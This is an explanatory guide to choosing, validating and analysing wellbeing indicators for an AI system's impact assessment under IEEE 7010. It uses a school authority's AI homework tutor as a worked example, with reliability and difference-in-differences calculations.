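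The World Health Organization's WHO-5 Well-Being Index has five statements about the past two weeks: feeling cheerful, feeling calm, feeling active, waking up rested, and having a daily life full of interesting things. People rate each from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and the assessor multiplies the total by 4 to get a score from 0 to 100. A pupil who answers 3 to everything scores 60. If she then starts sleeping badly and her answer about waking up rested drops to 1, her score falls to 52. Her answer to the life satisfaction question might well stay the same, since two weeks of tiredness may not change how she sees her life as a whole.

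Julie Butler and Margaret Kern's PERMA-Profiler (2016) is much longer, with 23 questions on scales from 0 to 10. It is named after the five elements of wellbeing in psychologist Martin Seligman's theory: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Each element has three questions, and the assessor averages the answers. The other eight questions cover negative emotion, physical health, loneliness and overall happiness. The result is a profile with a separate score for each element, so an assessor could see accomplishment rise while relationships get worse. Butler and Kern developed it with adults, and 23 questions is a lot for a child.

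| Scale | Questions | Answers | Score | Main coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction question | 1 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | Life evaluation |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | 5 | 1 to 7 | 5 to 35 | Life evaluation |
| WHO-5 | 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 100 | Mood, energy and interest over two weeks |
| PERMA-Profiler | 23 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 for each element | Five elements of flourishing, with extra questions on health, loneliness and negative emotion |

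Researchers have used all four widely, though it is a separate matter whether the scores are valid for judging a particular AI system.

### What kind of indicator to choose

General scales can pick up effects that nobody predicted, and people can answer them whether or not they have the system. But a pupil's life satisfaction depends far more on her friends, family and health than on her maths homework, so even a real effect of the tutor may be too small to see.

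A question about the product itself is more sensitive to the product's effects, but usually a worse indicator. Suppose the authority asks pupils whether they agree that "the tutor makes me less worried about maths". Pupils at the 10 schools without the tutor can't answer, and nobody can answer before launch, so there is no comparison group and no baseline. Pupils may also say kind things about the tutor out of politeness. The authority would do better to ask all 4,000 pupils how worried they are about maths, without mentioning the tutor. That question is close enough to the tutor's purpose for answers to change if the tutor has an effect, and pupils who have never heard of the tutor can still answer it.

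Anyone who needs a question to measure wellbeing should look for an existing one first. Partnership on AI points out that good wellbeing metrics took a long time to develop, and that people who build AI products probably shouldn't create their own.

The choice between subjective and objective indicators depends partly on how intrusive the measurement is. Wristbands would record pupils' sleep more accurately than a questionnaire, but few parents would want a school authority to fit 4,000 children with them. Other concerns need a subjective indicator. If teachers work the same hours as before but feel that a machine is now supervising them, a time sheet will not record the change. As with crime and the fear of crime, an assessor often wants both kinds of indicator.

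Choosing an objective indicator also involves a judgement about what to count. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* warns that metrics may create an "illusion of objectivity" and so put political decisions beyond the reach of democratic processes. Somebody has to decide that a maths mark belongs on the tutor's dashboard and an evening with friends doesn't, and the fact that the mark is a number doesn't make that decision any more scientific.

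IEEE 7010's developers tend to favour using many indicators. Musikanski, of the Happiness Alliance, argues that assessors must use indicators that fully encompass community wellbeing if it is truly to count. Schiff, Murahwi and colleagues concede that life satisfaction and affect are extremely powerful measures even on their own, but still consider a broad assessment necessary because AI systems affect many of the parts of life that determine wellbeing.

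The argument for breadth is a good reason to consider many impacts, but a weaker reason to measure them all. The four scales above already come to 34 questions, and a tired pupil will start answering at random well before the end. More indicators also mean more false positives. With 20 unrelated indicators and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about one will appear to show an effect even if the system has none. A company with 20 results can also nearly always find two or three favourable ones to advertise.

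An assessor therefore needs a way to shorten the list. *Well‐Being in the Nation* describes an American project that did this by consulting 108 people from 69 organisations. They judged candidate measures by criteria such as importance, objectivity and effectiveness, feasibility and usability, and 18 communities helped to test the measures. A school authority can't run a process that large, but it can apply the same criteria in an afternoon. For an AI system, it should also consider whether the system could plausibly change the indicator by enough to notice.

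This extra criterion rules out most national statistics. In a country with 3 million pupils, even if the tutor raised the life satisfaction of 2,000 of them by a whole point, the national average would rise by less than 0.001. Such an indicator is often easy to adapt to a smaller group, because many national statistics come from a question that the assessor can ask the people affected. The authority then keeps the tested wording and can compare its own results with the national ones. Other national statistics, such as life expectancy, can't be adapted to a smaller group.

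Another question is who draws up the list of indicators. IEEE bases the standard on both "scientifically valid" indices and stakeholder engagement, and the two may not agree. The case for a fixed list is that it would let buyers compare products and stop companies from choosing the indicators on which they expect to do well.

Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian make the opposite case in *Democratising Measurement* (2022). They argue that wellbeing is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Saying that a child is doing well, for example, describes her but also implies a view of what is good for a child. Choosing indicators therefore involves a value judgement, and scientists are not the only people entitled to make it. For public policy, Alexandrova and Fabian think the responsible course is to make that judgement through a legitimate process that includes everyone with a stake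 in the research, rather than to treat wellbeing as a technical term or let researchers decide among themselves. To show that this is feasible, they worked with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to develop a shared concept of thriving.

This argument seems right about what to measure, but it applies less to how to measure it. Parents can tell an assessor that sleep matters more than marks, and no expert can overrule them, but they have no particular insight into whether a question about bedtimes will produce reliable answers. It would be sensible to let the people affected choose the concerns and someone with survey experience choose or write the questions.

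*A Co-Created Assessment Framework to Measure Inclusive Health and Wellbeing* describes how researchers chose indicators for a project in Las Palmeras, a neighbourhood in southern Europe. They combined existing indicators and scales with the views of residents and community organisations, translated what local people said into indicators, and settled the list after three rounds of consultation. Most of the indicators covered changes that the project might at least partly cause. The rest described the local context, which helps readers interpret the results but doesn't measure success. Few AI companies will hold three rounds of consultation, but one round before the list is final would be better than none.

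The division can also go wrong on the technical side. *Assessing impacts of human-elephant conflict on human wellbeing* used focus groups in Kenya to learn what local residents understood by wellbeing, then used statistical analysis to produce ten indices. It dropped two of them, including the health index, because the answers within each were too weakly related. This was statistically reasonable, since an average of unrelated answers means little, but the residents presumably still cared about their health. When a concern fails a technical test, the assessor should try to write better questions before dropping it.

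### A dashboard for the homework tutor

The school authority lets pupils, parents and teachers choose one concern each, and its staff choose the rest. The pupils' groups pick sleep. Staff look for the wording in Health Behaviour in School-aged Children, an international survey that has asked pupils when they go to bed and get up. The teachers pick marking time, which the OECD covers in its Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS). The parents pick arguments about homework, but staff find no suitable question and have to write one themselves.

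| Indicator | Who supplies it | Domain | Source | Reason | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 score, 0 to 100 | Pupils | Psychological or mental wellbeing | World Health Organization | A general measure, in case of effects that nobody predicted | None |
| Hours in bed on school nights | Pupils | Health | Health Behaviour in School-aged Children | The pupils' choice; they expect to keep going late | Past week instead of a usual week |
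| Maths test score | Schools | Education | The authority's existing tests | The benefit that the tutor is for | None |
| Evenings with an argument about homework, 0 to 7 | Parents | Community | The authority's own question | The parents' choice; they expect fewer arguments, or different ones | New question, so no earlier results for comparison |
| Hours spent marking in the past week | Teachers | Work | TALIS | The teachers' choice; the tutor marks homework but also produces reports | Includes time spent reading any reports on pupils' work |
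| *Rejected:* minutes a pupil spends on the tutor each week | Supplier's log | None | Supplier | More minutes could be good or bad for a pupil | Not applicable |

The authority rejects minutes of use as an indicator, even though the supplier offers the figure free and wants it on the dashboard. A pupil might spend two hours on the tutor because she has found she likes maths, or because she is stuck at 11 p.m. Schools without the tutor would all score zero, so they could not serve as a comparison. The authority should still keep the usage log, because it may help explain the other results. If pupils sleep less, for instance, the authority could check what time they used the tutor.

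The question about arguments is the weakest indicator in the table. Nobody has tested it, parents and children may disagree about what an argument is, and it fits poorly in the community domain, since none of the twelve domains is specifically about family life. The authority includes it because the parents asked for it. It could first try the question on a dozen parents and ask them what they think it means.

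No row covers the concern of the girl who phones her friend when she is stuck, although it came second in the pupils' vote. The WHO-5 has no question about friends, so if the tutor makes pupils a little lonelier, the dashboard may well not show it. The authority should add this concern to its published list and reconsider it when it revises the dashboard.

Before the first survey, staff should also write down which direction would count as an improvement for each indicator. This is straightforward for sleep and test scores but less so for arguments. Fewer arguments could mean that evenings have become calmer or that parents have stopped looking at the homework, and somebody would have to ask the parents to find out which.

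## Checking that the indicators are valid for this use

IEEE describes its document as grounded in "scientifically valid" indices that are already in use, and Schiff and colleagues call the rigorous research behind the indicators a "hallmark feature". The well-known scales do have years of research behind them, which a product team's new questionnaire would lack. But researchers mostly did that work to compare countries, study what makes people happy or screen patients. A scale that works well for those purposes may still be bad at showing whether one product changed anything for the people it reached, which is what an assessor wants to know.

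### Validity belongs to a use

*Validity*, a chapter of the 2014 testing standards issued by three American associations in education and psychology, gives the usual professional definition of validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Because the definition depends on the use, the chapter treats the phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake. Evidence that a maths test places pupils in the right course, for example, doesn't justify using the scores to evaluate teachers. Anyone who uses scores for a new purpose has to supply evidence for that use. In an IEEE 7010 assessment, that responsibility lies with the organisation that draws up the dashboard rather than the psychologist who wrote the original scale.

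Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends this definition because it makes interpretation and use a single idea, and she considers it progress after a century of disagreement. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and his colleagues disagree. They think an instrument is valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores, and that how people use the scores is a separate matter. This view has some appeal, since a thermometer measures temperature regardless of how the reading is used.

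Larroulet Philippi (2020), in *Valid for What?*, argues that the causal definition fails once we specify how strong the causal link must be. If every change in the attribute must change the score, and nothing else may change it, no questionnaire passes, because questionnaires have a limited number of possible answers and people's moods affect which they give. If any causal link is enough, far too many measures pass. For example, if worry about maths kept pupils awake, and lack of sleep made them yawn at morning registration, a count of yawns would be a valid measure of worry about maths. Larroulet Philippi concludes that how strong the link must be depends on what the measurement is for.

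This seems right, but an assessor doesn't have to settle the argument. Even on Borsboom's definition, a scale could measure life satisfaction and still be far too coarse to detect the effect of a homework tutor.

### Reliability and the single score

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than random error. It runs from 0 (all random error) to 1 (no random error). Researchers usually estimate it by giving people the same questions twice within a short time, or by checking how closely answers to a scale's different questions agree.

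Suppose the invented school authority considers giving the Satisfaction With Life Scale, with its totals from 5 to 35, to the parents. Assume that the totals have a standard deviation of 6 points (a measure of how far people typically are from the average) and that the scale's reliability is 0.80. A real assessor would take both figures from a study of similar people or from the baseline survey. The typical error in one person's total, which psychologists call the standard error of measurement, is then:

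6 × √(1 − 0.80) = 6 × √0.20 ≈ 2.7 points

A change is the difference between two totals, each with its own error, so the typical error in a change is √2 × 2.7, or about 3.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96, the usual figure for 95% confidence, gives 7.4 points. Among parents whose satisfaction had stayed the same, about one in twenty would show a larger change through random error.

A mother whose score falls from 24 in September to 19 in December may therefore be less satisfied with her life, or may have filled in the second form after a bad day at work, and nobody can tell which from the two totals. The threshold of 7.4 points is about a quarter of the scale's range, so the authority should not use the scale to identify individual families whom the tutor has harmed.

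A group average can detect much smaller changes than one parent's total can, because errors that raise some parents' totals and lower others' largely cancel out. The typical error in an average change is 3.8 points divided by the square root of the number of people, which is 0.38 points for 100 parents. For 2,000 parents, one for each pupil in the first 10 schools, it is about 0.085, and the 95% margin is about 0.17. The real margin would be wider, since parents' lives also change for reasons unrelated to the tutor, and families at the same school share some of those reasons.

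Averaging reduces only errors that vary randomly from person to person. If all the parents answer the week the school sends reports home, their answers may all be off in the same direction, and averaging 2,000 of them would reduce that shared error no more than averaging 20.

A scale's reliability also depends on how much the respondents differ from one another. If the parents' scores had a standard deviation of 4 points instead of the 6 in the example, and the typical error stayed at 2.7, the reliability would fall from 0.80 to 0.55. A high reliability in a varied national sample may therefore not hold in one town.

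### Construct validity and what wellbeing is

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the concept it is named after, for a given use. One common fault is that a scale leaves out part of the concept, as an anxiety test would if it covered only physical reactions. Another is that it also measures something irrelevant, as a maths test does when pupils who are still learning English can't follow the questions. Experts can look for both faults by comparing the questions with the concept, and researchers can ask people what they were thinking about when they answered.

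Statistical evidence comes from the answers themselves and from their relation to other measures. *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) describes the original evidence for the Satisfaction With Life Scale. A single underlying dimension accounted for 66% of the variation in answers to the scale's five statements, which suggests that they measure the same thing. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, scores on the scale had a correlation of 0.43 with ratings from a long interview about how active and self-directed they were. That is adequate by the standards of the field, though the two measures share only about 18% of their variation. The scale had higher correlations, of 0.62 to 0.68, with two single-question measures of how people's lives were going (*Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale*).

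This is reasonable evidence that the scale ranks people roughly correctly at one moment, but it has little bearing on whether their scores would change if a product made their lives slightly worse.

The philosophers Alexandrova and Haybron have a deeper complaint, which is that in practice wellbeing researchers rely on statistics and neglect the question of what wellbeing is. They accept the logic of construct validation, in which researchers start from a plausible idea of the concept, check that the answers fit together and then check that the scores fit what else people know. Physicists worked out what temperature is and how to measure it through a similar back-and-forth.

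One example is PANAS, a popular 20-item mood questionnaire. Its developers started with a long list of English mood words and used statistics to shorten it. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but leaves out joy, sadness, stress and weariness. PANAS could therefore miss the stress and weariness that an AI tutor might cause if pupils use it late at night.

Their other example concerns which correlations a good measure should have. Life evaluation is more closely related to income and other material conditions, while measures of feeling are more closely related to having friends to count on and being treated with respect. Some researchers prefer life evaluation because of its link with living conditions. Alexandrova and Haybron reply that statistics can't show which measure is better, because this depends on what matters for wellbeing. The choice could affect the verdict on the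 tutor. If pupils give up evenings with friends to do more exercises, their answers about yesterday's feelings might get worse while their life satisfaction stayed the same.

Alexandrova and Haybron propose that researchers should also test for "normative validity", which is whether a measure respects what is important about the thing it measures. They admit that this is a lot to ask of scientists, and that philosophers disagree about how important life satisfaction is. They also accept that PANAS may be a reasonable measure despite its origins. Their criticism is therefore a reason to justify the choice of scale, not to give up on scales. The dashboard's "reason" column is a good place for that justification, provided that the entry explains why the indicator matters to the people affected, which "widely used" does not.

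### Whether anyone can average happiness

People who answer 8 out of 10 are presumably more satisfied than they would be at 7, but nobody has shown that the step from 7 to 8 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4. Averaging the answers assumes that they are *cardinal*, meaning that the steps are equal, rather than *ordinal*, meaning that they give only an order.

Unequal steps on a rating scale can reverse a comparison. Suppose half the pupils with the tutor rate their lives 4 and the other half 9, while every pupil without it answers 6. The tutor group is ahead, averaging 6.5 against 6. But if each step above 6 represents only a third as much extra satisfaction as a step lower down, a 9 is worth 7. The same answers then give the tutor group an average of 5.5, which puts it behind.

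*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) makes a general statistical argument for this worry. It shows that ordered answers establish which of two groups is happier on average only under very strict conditions. With three possible answers, for example, the ranking holds only if nobody in the happier group chooses the lowest and nobody in the other group chooses the highest. Real surveys are unlikely ever to meet such conditions. Researchers can relax them by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, but the ranking is then secure only if both groups have exactly the same spread.

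In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known topics in happiness research, including the effects of marriage and disability. None of the findings held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. They acknowledge that some results are harder to reverse, because doing so requires a more skewed distribution.

*A Happy Probability* (2024), an Oxford working paper, responds that researchers should ask how close the answers are to cardinal. If the steps between answers are nearly equal, treating them as equal makes no practical difference. This is a good answer to an objection about what is logically possible, but researchers still have to show that the steps are nearly equal.

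*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia to test whether satisfaction in one year predicted what people did by the next. For instance, it compared satisfaction with housing with whether people moved house, and job satisfaction with whether they left their jobs. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction number predicted better than a set of economic and social variables, such as income and education. Some margins were tiny. In Germany, the model with satisfaction explained 9.1% of the variation in house moves and the rival model 8.9%. Kaiser and Oswald say that a purist could find 9 out of 12 unconvincing.

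Their finding about the shape of the relationship is more relevant to Bond and Lang's objection. As satisfaction rose, the probability of leaving fell in a nearly straight line, as it might if people used the steps of the scale evenly. But this pattern shows that the steps represent equal differences in feeling only if feelings also affect actions linearly.

The study is strong evidence that the answers aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they can be used to judge a homework tutor. Moving house and separating from a partner are major events, while a tutor may affect someone's satisfaction only slightly. A 12-year-old pupil also can't drop maths the way an unhappy tenant can move house.

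The authority can deal with much of the problem by publishing how many pupils chose each answer as well as the average. If a larger share of the tutor group is above the line wherever a reader draws one on the scale, that group's average is higher whatever the size of the steps between answers, as long as each answer means the same in both groups. If the tutor group has the larger share above some lines and the smaller share above others, as in the example of the 4s and 9s, the authority should describe the pupils who are doing badly and not rely on the average.

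### Whether the same answer means the same thing

*The comparability of subjective scales* names two conditions for comparing people's answers. Answers must rise evenly with feelings, as discussed above, and a point on the scale must mean the same for different people and at different times. Psychologists call the second condition *measurement invariance*. They test it by fitting the same statistical model to each group's answers and checking whether people with the same underlying level of wellbeing tend to give the same answers, whichever group they are in. They need to repeat the test for new groups and translations. As Larroulet Philippi notes, researchers don't assume that a scale validated in France will work in Chile.

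One threat to validity is response style, a person's habitual way of using a scale. Some people avoid the ends and others agree with nearly everything. Bond and Lang point out that when a question has only three possible answers, researchers can't tell whether men are happier than women or have lower standards for calling themselves happy. With four or more answers, researchers can test whether groups use the same standards, given some assumptions about how happiness is distributed. Bond and Lang rejected the hypothesis of equal standards in every case they could test.

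That is a more serious problem for league tables of countries than for the school authority, which will look at changes in the same pupils. A girl who never gives anything a 10 in September probably won't in December either. But the tutor itself might change how pupils answer. If it calls every correct answer "brilliant", pupils may become more generous with high marks, including when they rate their own lives. The authority could check by asking pupils in both September and December to rate the life of an imaginary pupil, described in the same words each time. If only the pupils with the tutor start giving that life higher marks, their standards have probably shifted.

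Adaptation, or getting used to things, causes a similar difficulty. Suppose teachers' wellbeing dips when the tutor arrives and recovers by spring. They may really feel better, or they may have lowered their standard for a good week. Alexandrova and Haybron describe the same ambiguity in research suggesting that happiness hardly changes in the long run. People may return to a personal set point, or the measures may be faulty. An indicator that doesn't depend on anybody's standards can help. If the teachers feel fine again but still spend two extra hours a week on reports, the authority shouldn't record the problem as solved.

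### Sensitivity to change

A scale is sensitive to change if its scores change when the thing it measures changes. The best evidence of this is an earlier study in which the scale detected a change of similar size in similar people. A correlation between two questionnaires completed on the same day does not show that either is sensitive to change.

An indicator's sensitivity to change can conflict with its stability over time. The OECD wrote its recommendations on subjective wellbeing for statistical offices, which want a series they can compare over many years. An assessor who has only one school term needs a more responsive measure. Van der Maden and colleagues warn that traditional instruments, which are designed to be consistent over time and place, may not suit technologies that quickly change the factors affecting wellbeing.

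Broad scales also dilute narrow effects. Suppose the tutor causes one pupil in ten to score one step lower on the WHO-5 item about waking up rested. Those pupils each lose 4 points out of 100, but the group's average falls by only 0.4 points, which the authority might easily miss. This is a good reason to measure hours in bed separately.

A scale can also have a ceiling effect. If a third of teachers already give the highest answer before the tutor is introduced, their later answers can show harm but not improvement. The baseline survey will reveal this problem.

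### What an assessor loses by rewording a question

If an organisation adapts an indicator, as IEEE 7010 allows, some of the evidence for the indicator's validity may no longer apply. According to *Validity*, interpretations based on a revised test need to be validated again.

Suppose the tutor's supplier suggests replacing "my life" in the Satisfaction With Life Scale with "my life since my child started using the tutor". This short edit would turn a question about life into one about the product. The published evidence on reliability and construct validity would no longer clearly apply, and the authority couldn't compare its totals with anyone else's.

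Even slight changes to a survey question can cause problems. In 2001 the British Household Panel Survey slightly changed the wording of its life satisfaction question and used faces on the answer scale. Bond and Lang report that most researchers thought the difference too minor to matter, but they "did not even download the data from that year". That may be excessive, but both choices relied on judgement. Nearby questions can also affect the answers to a question whose wording stays the same. In every year but one, the American General Social Survey asked about general happiness straight after happiness in marriage, which may have affected the answers.

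Researchers handled the American problem with split-ballot experiments, which give different versions of a survey to different people. The authority could do the same at baseline by giving a random half of the pupils the original question and the rest the adapted one. If the two halves answer very differently, the new wording has changed what the question measures. Similar averages would be reassuring, though they wouldn't prove that the two versions are equally sensitive to change.

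There is still a good case for some adaptation. Van der Maden and colleagues favour fitting measures to the context and updating them as a community's needs change. They acknowledge that this makes validation harder and the measures less stable, and call the conflict an open question. For a single assessment, the simplest compromise is to leave the established scale unchanged and add a separate question after it, so that the scale's results can still be used if the new question proves useless.

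### The missing evidence for AI systems

Schiff and colleagues cite no study that validates a set of indicators for detecting an AI system's effects. Four years later, van der Maden and colleagues still found no agreed process even for choosing which dimensions to measure.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for research that makes human flourishing a technical target for AI. It also says that what makes a good life can vary with culture, personal development and circumstances, which makes it less likely that one set of indicators will suit every system. A buyer told that a supplier used "validated wellbeing metrics" should ask who took part in the validation and what change the metrics had to detect.

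### Accepting, adapting or rejecting an indicator

An organisation can check each indicator in five steps:

1. Write down the use in one sentence, including the people, the change of interest and the period. For example: "to detect whether pupils aged 11 to 14 spend less time in bed on school nights after a term with the tutor".
2. Look for evidence on reliability, construct validity, invariance and sensitivity to change from similar people and a similar use. Note what is missing.
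3. Ask about a dozen of the people affected to answer the question aloud and explain their answers.
4. Estimate the smallest average change that the indicator could detect in a group of this size, and compare it with the change that the system could plausibly cause.
5. Check the baseline answers for ceiling effects, and for groups who seem to read the question differently.

The organisation should accept an indicator unchanged if the evidence for its validity comes from a use close to the intended one and the likely effect is large enough to detect. If the only problem is something like a difficult word or the wrong time period, it should adapt the question, test the new version and record the change. It should reject an indicator if people still misunderstand it after a revision, if the comparison group can't answer it, or if any plausible effect would be too small to detect.

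Under these rules, the authority would reject the Satisfaction With Life Scale for parents. If the tutor lowered life satisfaction by 2 points in one family in fifty, the average would fall by 0.04 points, well within even the optimistic margin of 0.17. The WHO-5 can stay as a general check for unexpected effects, as long as nobody treats an unchanged average as proof that the tutor is harmless. The question about hours in bed needs a quick trial because the authority changed the time period it covers. The parents' question about arguments can stay on trial for the first term, but the authority shouldn't base a decision on it alone.

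## Collecting data and estimating the system's effect

Once the dashboard is ready, an organisation that follows IEEE 7010 collects its data (the third activity) and analyses them (the first half of the fourth) to find out how the AI system affected people's wellbeing. This is harder than finding out whether their wellbeing changed, because some of the change would have happened without the system.

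### The data plan

Schiff and colleagues expect the organisation to write a plan before it collects any data, covering what it will collect, from whom, how, how often and when. The baseline should cover users, other stakeholders and the comparison group.

The plan for the invented school authority could fit on one page:

- **Who:** all 4,000 pupils, one parent of each pupil, and the maths teachers in all 20 schools.
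- **When:** the second week of September, before any school has the tutor, and the first week of December, on the same days everywhere.
- **From the supplier:** usage logs for the first 10 schools and the date of every software update.
- **Analysis:** which indicator matters most, how staff will calculate the effect, and how large a difference would worry them.

The analysis entry is easy to leave out and probably the most important. Without it, staff could pick the most flattering indicator after seeing the data. Researchers guard against this by preregistering their studies, which means filing the plan publicly before they have the data. The authority could publish its page on its website in September.

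Evaluators can't make up for a missing baseline later. For example, a pupil asked in December how satisfied she was in September will answer partly based on how she feels in December.

Privacy limits what the authority can analyse. Schiff and colleagues mention mouse clicks, physiological readings and facial expressions as possible data, and refer to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The authority's dashboard doesn't need such intrusive data, but its surveys can't be anonymous, because staff must link each pupil's two forms to see how she changed. Staff could give each pupil a random code and have someone outside the schools keep the list that matches codes to names.

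The authority could estimate the average effect without linking each pupil's September and December answers. If nearly the same pupils answer both times, it needs only the average change in each of the 20 schools. But without the link, staff could not tell whether the pupils who were already unhappy in September got worse, or which pupils failed to answer in December.

### Why a change is hard to attribute

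Schiff and colleagues concede that linking changes over time to a particular AI product is "conceptually and empirically challenging". They think organisations should improve the assessment rather than give it up. This is reasonable, but they don't explain how to choose a study design or how many people to survey, and a poor choice of either can make the results worthless.

Wellbeing can change with the time of year, which makes a system's effect harder to estimate. Between September and December, for example, the evenings get darker, new pupils make friends and teachers set tests. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely, but they also socialised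 slightly less. Since everyone in the trial used the chatbot, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Self-selection can also bias the estimate. In the same trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so it is unclear whether long conversations made people lonelier or lonelier people chose to talk for longer. Comparing heavy and light users of the homework tutor would have the same weakness, since the difference might mostly reflect which pupils find maths difficult.

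People also drop out of studies. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. About 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, against 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. The researchers got similar estimates when they gave extra weight to participants who resembled those who dropped out, although weighting can only correct for differences that were measured.

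Even a little drop-out can bias the result. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 pupils with the tutor miss the December survey, and they would have rated their lives 5 on average while the rest average 7.1. The true average is 7.0, so losing 5% of pupils has raised the measured average by 0.1.

Other technologies can also affect the comparison. If pupils who are waiting for the tutor use a general chatbot at home, the authority is comparing the tutor with whatever they use instead. Zhao and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. A school authority can't do that in 4,000 homes, but it can ask pupils in both surveys what they use for homework.

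Finally, the product may change during the evaluation. If the supplier updates the tutor in October, the December results cover two versions, and the schools that join in January may get a third. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI that affirms whatever its users think, used a fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024 for experiments in early 2026. This kept the treatment constant, but the model was more than a year old by then. The authority could ask the supplier to postpone large updates until after the December survey.

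### Four ways to make the comparison

**Before-and-after measurement** is the cheapest design. The authority surveys only the schools that get the tutor, once before and once after, and attributes any change to the tutor. This works if the indicator is normally steady and the effect is large and sudden. For example, if the time teachers spend marking drops from six hours to two in the week schools start using the tutor, the authority doesn't need a comparison group to explain the drop.

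In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The model used personal information about some participants but not others. How competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A company that introduced personalisation and surveyed its users only before and after would probably have attributed the change to the new feature.

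In a **matched comparison**, the authority looks for schools without the tutor that resemble the schools with it, for instance in size, test results and family income. It can match schools only on what it has recorded. If the first 10 schools got the tutor because their head teachers were keen, the authority's records won't show which schools without it have equally keen heads.

With a baseline from both groups, the authority can subtract the change in the comparison schools from the change in the tutor schools, a calculation known as *difference in differences*. This removes any constant gap between the groups, such as one group being happier to begin with. It assumes that, without the tutor, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If surveys from earlier years show that wellbeing in the two groups rose and fell together, that assumption is more believable, though not proven.

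The authority already plans a **phased introduction**, with the waiting schools as the comparison group. This is easy to defend to parents because every school eventually gets the tutor. But the comparison ends when the second 10 schools get it, so the authority can estimate the effect of one term with the tutor but not of three years.

How the authority picks the first 10 schools matters more than the phasing. If heads volunteer, the design is a matched comparison with a time limit. If the authority draws lots, it has a **randomised trial** that lasts one term. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. With only 20 schools, the groups could still differ considerably, so the authority might first pair similar schools and toss a coin to decide which school in each pair goes first.

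Even in a randomised trial, participants can drop out, the system can be updated, and evaluators must decide what the comparison group should do. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned people to spend 10 minutes a day either using the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. It therefore estimated the chatbot's effect compared with word games, which may not be what people would otherwise do with the time. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), researchers found that AI companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. But in another study, texting a chatbot daily reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer daily. A supplier could therefore make the same chatbot look more or less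 effective by choosing what to compare it with.

The natural alternative to the tutor is homework as usual. But if the authority could have spent the money on an after-school maths club, it would learn more by giving some of the schools a club.

### Working out the tutor's effect

Suppose the authority draws lots and adds the OECD's life satisfaction question to the pupils' survey to compare the answers with national figures. Assume that the answers have a standard deviation of 2 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every pupil answers both times.

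| Average life satisfaction | September | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 schools with the tutor | 7.0 | 7.1 | +0.1 |
| 10 schools waiting for it | 7.0 | 7.2 | +0.2 |
| Difference | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Life satisfaction rose by 0.1 in schools with the tutor and by 0.2 in schools without it, so the difference in differences is −0.1. The best single estimate is that the tutor made pupils slightly less satisfied, even though the supplier could truthfully advertise that satisfaction rose by 0.1 in schools that used it.

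The next step is to work out how far chance alone could have moved that estimate. If the correlation between a pupil's two answers is 0.6, the standard deviation of the changes is:

2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)) ≈ 1.79 points

With 2,000 pupils in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two average changes is:

1.79 × √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000) ≈ 0.057 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.11, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.01. The interval only just includes zero, and someone who disliked the tutor might call the result nearly conclusive.

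The calculation is wrong, however, because it treats 4,000 pupils as if they had nothing to do with one another. Pupils at the same school share teachers, outbreaks of flu and a new canteen menu, so their answers tend to move together. The *intraclass correlation* measures this. It is the share of the variation in pupils' changes that lies between schools rather than within them. Suppose it is only 0.01. With 200 pupils per school, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

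1 + (200 − 1) × 0.01 = 2.99

The standard error grows by the square root of that, from 0.057 to 0.098, and the interval now runs from −0.29 to 0.09. In other words, the 4,000 pupils provide about as much information as 1,340 unrelated children would. (A careful analyst would also allow for there being only 20 schools, which stretches the interval to about −0.31 to 0.11.)

The interval includes both zero and an average fall of a quarter of a point, so the authority can't conclude either that the tutor lowered life satisfaction or that it is harmless. The rise of 0.1 in the tutor schools is no evidence of a benefit. If the supplier had promised an improvement of half a point, the authority could say with some confidence that pupils didn't get it, at least in the first term.

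Staff could have foreseen most of this in September. Researchers usually plan a study by calculating the size of the true effect it would have an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.27 points here. If nobody expects a homework tutor to change a child's life satisfaction by that much, the survey is unlikely to show whether the tutor has an effect.

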